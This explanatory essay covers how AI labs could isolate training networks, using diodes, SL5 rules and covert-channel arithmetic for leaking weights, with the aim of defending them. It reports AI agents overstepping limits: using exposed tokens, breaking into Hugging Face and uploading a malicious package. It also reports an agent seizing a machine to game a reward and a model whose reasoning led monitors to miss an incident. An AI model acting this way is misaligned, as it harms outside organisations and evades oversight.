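The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. There is little point in restricting what anyone can download, but the exemption had the odd result that a lab might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

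In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it had still not rescinded the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the rescission formal in November 2026. The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and it mainly concerns chips and overseas data centres that rent out computing power. The United States therefore appears to have no export licence requirement specifically for weights, although the new rule makes it harder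 for Chinese companies to get computers for training their own.

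## Training that needs two-way connections

The checks at intake and release suit files that arrive once or leave once. Much AI training involves an exchange, in which the training network sends data out and what comes back depends on what was sent. Classified networks face a smaller version of this problem when a receiving computer sends back acknowledgements. In training, the outgoing data can be far larger than an acknowledgement, and the training doesn't work without it.

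Thiergart and colleagues prohibit any connection between the SL5 Network and outside networks, but screened data can enter through the staging area. They also prohibit direct network links between Weight Enclaves at different sites. A lab that followed these rules would have to find a substitute for each exchange below.

| Kind of training | What goes out | What comes in | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
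| Crawling for pages the model needs | Page requests | Web pages | Copy widely and choose inside |
| Reinforcement learning with web tools | Searches, clicks, download requests | Pages and software | Offline copies, simulated tools |
| Human feedback | The model's answers | Ratings | Batches, or raters inside the network |
| Training across several sites | Updates to the weights | Updates to the weights | Encrypted discs |

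### Crawling for what the model lacks

Suppose tests show that a half-trained model knows little about medicine in Swahili. The lab could have its crawler, the program that downloads web pages, look for pages on that subject. But the crawler's requests would show outsiders where the model is weak. An attacker who saw those requests could also publish poisoned pages on the same subject for the crawler to download.

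Malware in the training network could also use the choice of pages as a covert channel. If the crawler picks from a billion known pages, each request can carry up to log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, so nine requests are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. If a thief compressed a 1 TB model sixteenfold, leaking it would take 46 years at a million requests a day, or 17 days at a billion requests a day.

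An inward diode would let the pages in but block the requests. The lab could instead run the crawler on the low side, give it no information about the model, and select pages after they have crossed. But if one page in 50 is useful, the lab has to download and screen 50 times as much text as it needs.

Sending the crawler its instructions in batches would leak less data. Once a week, someone could approve a list of 100 topics from a fixed menu of 1,024 and carry it to the crawler. The list could carry about 1,000 bits, because the order of the topics could encode data. Alphabetizing the list would reduce that to about 470 bits. That is still enough for nearly two 256-bit encryption keys, but far less than could leak through a crawler that takes its instructions directly from the training network.

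### Reinforcement learning with live web tools

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Many tasks now require the model to search the web, install software or use a website. Even reading a web page involves an outward flow, because the model first has to send a request and can put almost anything in it.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes such an environment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with tools such as a browser and a way to install software. The software came from an internal service that kept copies of public packages. Some training and test runs could also reach websites through a centrally controlled web cache.

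Agents could do more than read through the web cache. In a May 2026 training run, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face login token that someone had left exposed on the internet. Later that month, agents in another research workload used similar tokens to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small web application there, which relayed further requests for them.

A strict one-way rule would forbid every search and click. For tasks that only involve reading, the lab can bring in offline copies of websites and software. The post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) proposes downloading Wikipedia for staff on an isolated network. A model could use the same copy.

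Offline copies go out of date, and they may lack something a task needs. In another of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried, but failed, to reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Tasks like this also caused trouble in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The 22% of its tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

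A lab that removes web access should therefore check that each task is still solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to do this for cybersecurity tests. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

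For tasks that involve posting, buying or sending email, a static copy of a website is not enough, and the lab needs a simulated one that responds. The data then stays inside the boundary, but the model can still learn bad habits there. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site. The site offered no way to set the update time, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time itself. The training program rewarded the agent, which could make similar behaviour more likely.

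Even with simulated tools, data has to cross a boundary inside the lab. Thiergart and colleagues put experiments that AI models write and run outside the Weight Enclaves, in confined environments, because only tested and signed code may run inside the enclaves. The same rule presumably applies to code that a model writes during reinforcement learning, since nobody could review all of it before it runs. Each tool call would then leave the enclave, and its result would come back.

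Suppose 10,000 agents each make one call every ten seconds, and each call contains 200 tokens at two bytes per token. The agents would send 400 kB/s in total. A cap that allowed this much traffic would also let a thief take the 1 TB model, once it was compressed, in 43 hours. The sandboxes can't be moved into the enclave to avoid this, because unsigned code is banned there. A lab could instead put them in a separate area whose only link is to the enclave, and cap the data leaving the two areas as a whole. The draft would have to change to allow this, since it caps everything that leaves the enclave, including traffic to the sandboxes.

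### Human feedback

People rate a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. If the raters are outside the network, an inward diode would stop them from seeing the answers, and an outward diode would stop their ratings from coming back.

The lab can send the model's answers out and bring the raters' judgements back in batches. Suppose the model writes 50,000 pairs of answers, each answer 500 tokens long. At two bytes per token, the answers take up 100 MB and would take just under three hours to send under a 10 kB/s cap. If raters only mark the better answer in each pair, their judgements fit in about 6 kB. A small checker can confirm that the returning file contains exactly 50,000 ones and zeros, but it can't detect careless or dishonest ratings.

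By the time the ratings return, the model may have changed so much that it would no longer give the answers that were rated. Labs often train a second model to predict people's ratings, and that model could score new answers continuously inside the enclave. Outside raters would then only need to send occasional batches of ratings to keep the second model accurate.

Bringing the raters inside would remove the delay, but the SL5 rules make this expensive. Every place with access to the SL5 Network must be in a physically hardened area, which Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. Only people with the highest of the standard's five clearance levels may enter one without an escort. A lab could vet a few dozen specialists to that level, but probably not thousands of freelance raters.

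### Training across several sites

A lab can divide a training run between data centres, perhaps because no single site has enough electricity. Each site computes changes to the weights from its share of the data, and the sites combine those changes so that all continue with the same model. The confidentiality and integrity rules allow this exchange if the sites have the same labels, but attackers may be able to reach the cable between the sites.

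If the only link were a diode from site A to site B, B could use A's changes, but A would never receive the combined model. A would keep working from an increasingly outdated copy, so its later changes would become less useful.

The updates are also very large. If each is 1 TB and the sites exchange one every ten seconds, each direction needs 100 GB/s, which is ten million times a 10 kB/s cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this need for bandwidth to enforce a treaty. Inspectors would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The chips could answer text prompts but couldn't usefully join a large training run elsewhere. A lab that caps outgoing data to protect its weights also prevents its own chips from usefully joining such a run.

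Under the SL5 draft, updates too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted discs. Discs can have a high average transfer rate. A van that delivers 1 TB in six hours averages 46 MB/s. But if the sites swap discs once a day instead of exchanging updates every ten seconds, they go 8,640 steps between exchanges. Their copies of the model diverge, and combining them may lose some of what each has learned.

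The draft's one example, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of discs. The example is sensible because much of the computing goes into attempting tasks, and a site can do that for a while with slightly old weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long-distance link could ever be safe enough to replace the discs. They doubt that even several encryption devices in a row would keep out a state attacker, but they also warn that relying on discs could make multi-site training impossible.

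Better training methods might shrink the updates until they fit under the cap. The weights would stay the same size, so this wouldn't help a thief send out a finished model. But someone who had the starting weights and could decrypt every update could rebuild the model. Each site would also be trusting numbers that nobody can read, so an attacker who controlled one site could corrupt the model at every site.

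### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during several cybersecurity tests. OpenAI used the same kind of environment for testing and training.

OpenAI's incident took place in July, while the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to send their own requests through it. They then used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure, where they expected to find answers to the test. The agents first reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

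*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so they had no barrier to break through. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

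In a separate test of Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard.

An inward diode would very probably have prevented the harm in Anthropic's four incidents, because every attack had to send data out. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A software setting can be wrong for months without anyone noticing, and Anthropic did not find one incident from January until August. To make the same mistake with a diode, somebody would have to connect another cable.

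But if the model runs outside the test environment, the two still need a two-way link to exchange commands and results. Anthropic's new rules for its partners allow this link and, by default, no other outside connection. A diode can't carry two-way traffic, so the lab would have to put a guard on the link or place the model and the test machines behind the same boundary.

At OpenAI, staff could have chosen software in advance and sent it to the package service through a diode. The agents would then have had no route through the service to Hugging Face, but they could still have taken over the service and left messages for one another there. Agents had already gained control of the service in June and caused an outage in early July, and all of that could have happened on a fully isolated network.

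A diode at the UK institute would also have prevented the harm, but it would have removed the web access the institute wanted the model to have.

Monitoring is the main alternative to blocking the connection. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. However, some monitors that review a run afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A diode keeps traffic one-way regardless of what the model writes.

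Both companies have since restricted internet access but kept some exceptions. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from the internet, except for a cached service that some of them need. It considers live web access for other research case by case, and enforces these limits with gateways and firewalls. Anthropic lets outside partners test unreleased models with internet access only if it can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

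### The cost of working on isolated networks

Some security specialists want labs to do their research on isolated networks, which would protect code and methods as well as weights. Programmers in armies and intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that labs can prepare now with little effect on their engineers. A lab could install spare network cables. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they use and look for an offline replacement for each. It could also give some staff a second computer for personal use and ask whether they like it. If the lab waits until the threat is urgent, its engineers will have to accept whatever the security team can come up with.

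The SL5 Task Force similarly wants labs to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to, without having to operate at that level before then.

The case against isolation is that researchers depend on remote work and outside software. Anthropic's security staff have called a true air gap impractical because of remote work. Outside software may become a more important obstacle as engineers rely more on AI tools from other companies, each of which would need its own installation inside the network. A frontier lab can at least run its own models there.

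In *Security*, a talk at an AI safety conference, Thiergart (2025) warned of "prohibitive productivity costs" from extreme compartmentalisation, where few employees may know about one another's work. Thiergart described air-gapping as a step that level 5 might require, so the talk is not evidence that isolated networks would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart did give other reasons to expect difficulty, namely that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres and that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens.

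In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The episode shows that a leading lab can absorb a large interruption. But the work was meant to harden connected systems, so it doesn't show how much research would slow without a connection.

Weak isolation can cause delays too. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. If an isolated network slowed research by 10%, the delay would be about five weeks a year. The two delays are not strictly comparable, because the pause affected only part of Anthropic's training and the 10% is a guess. Isolation would not remove all risk. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways an attacker might get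 in.

Neither side has measured how much isolation slows AI research. A lab could get a first estimate by moving one team to an isolated network for a few months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team that stays connected. The slowdown will probably depend on the kind of work. Pretraining on text that arrived last month loses little, while reinforcement learning with web tools needs new tasks and simulated websites. Multi-site training may be the hardest to replace, because without it a lab needs one site with enough power for the whole run, which can take years to build.
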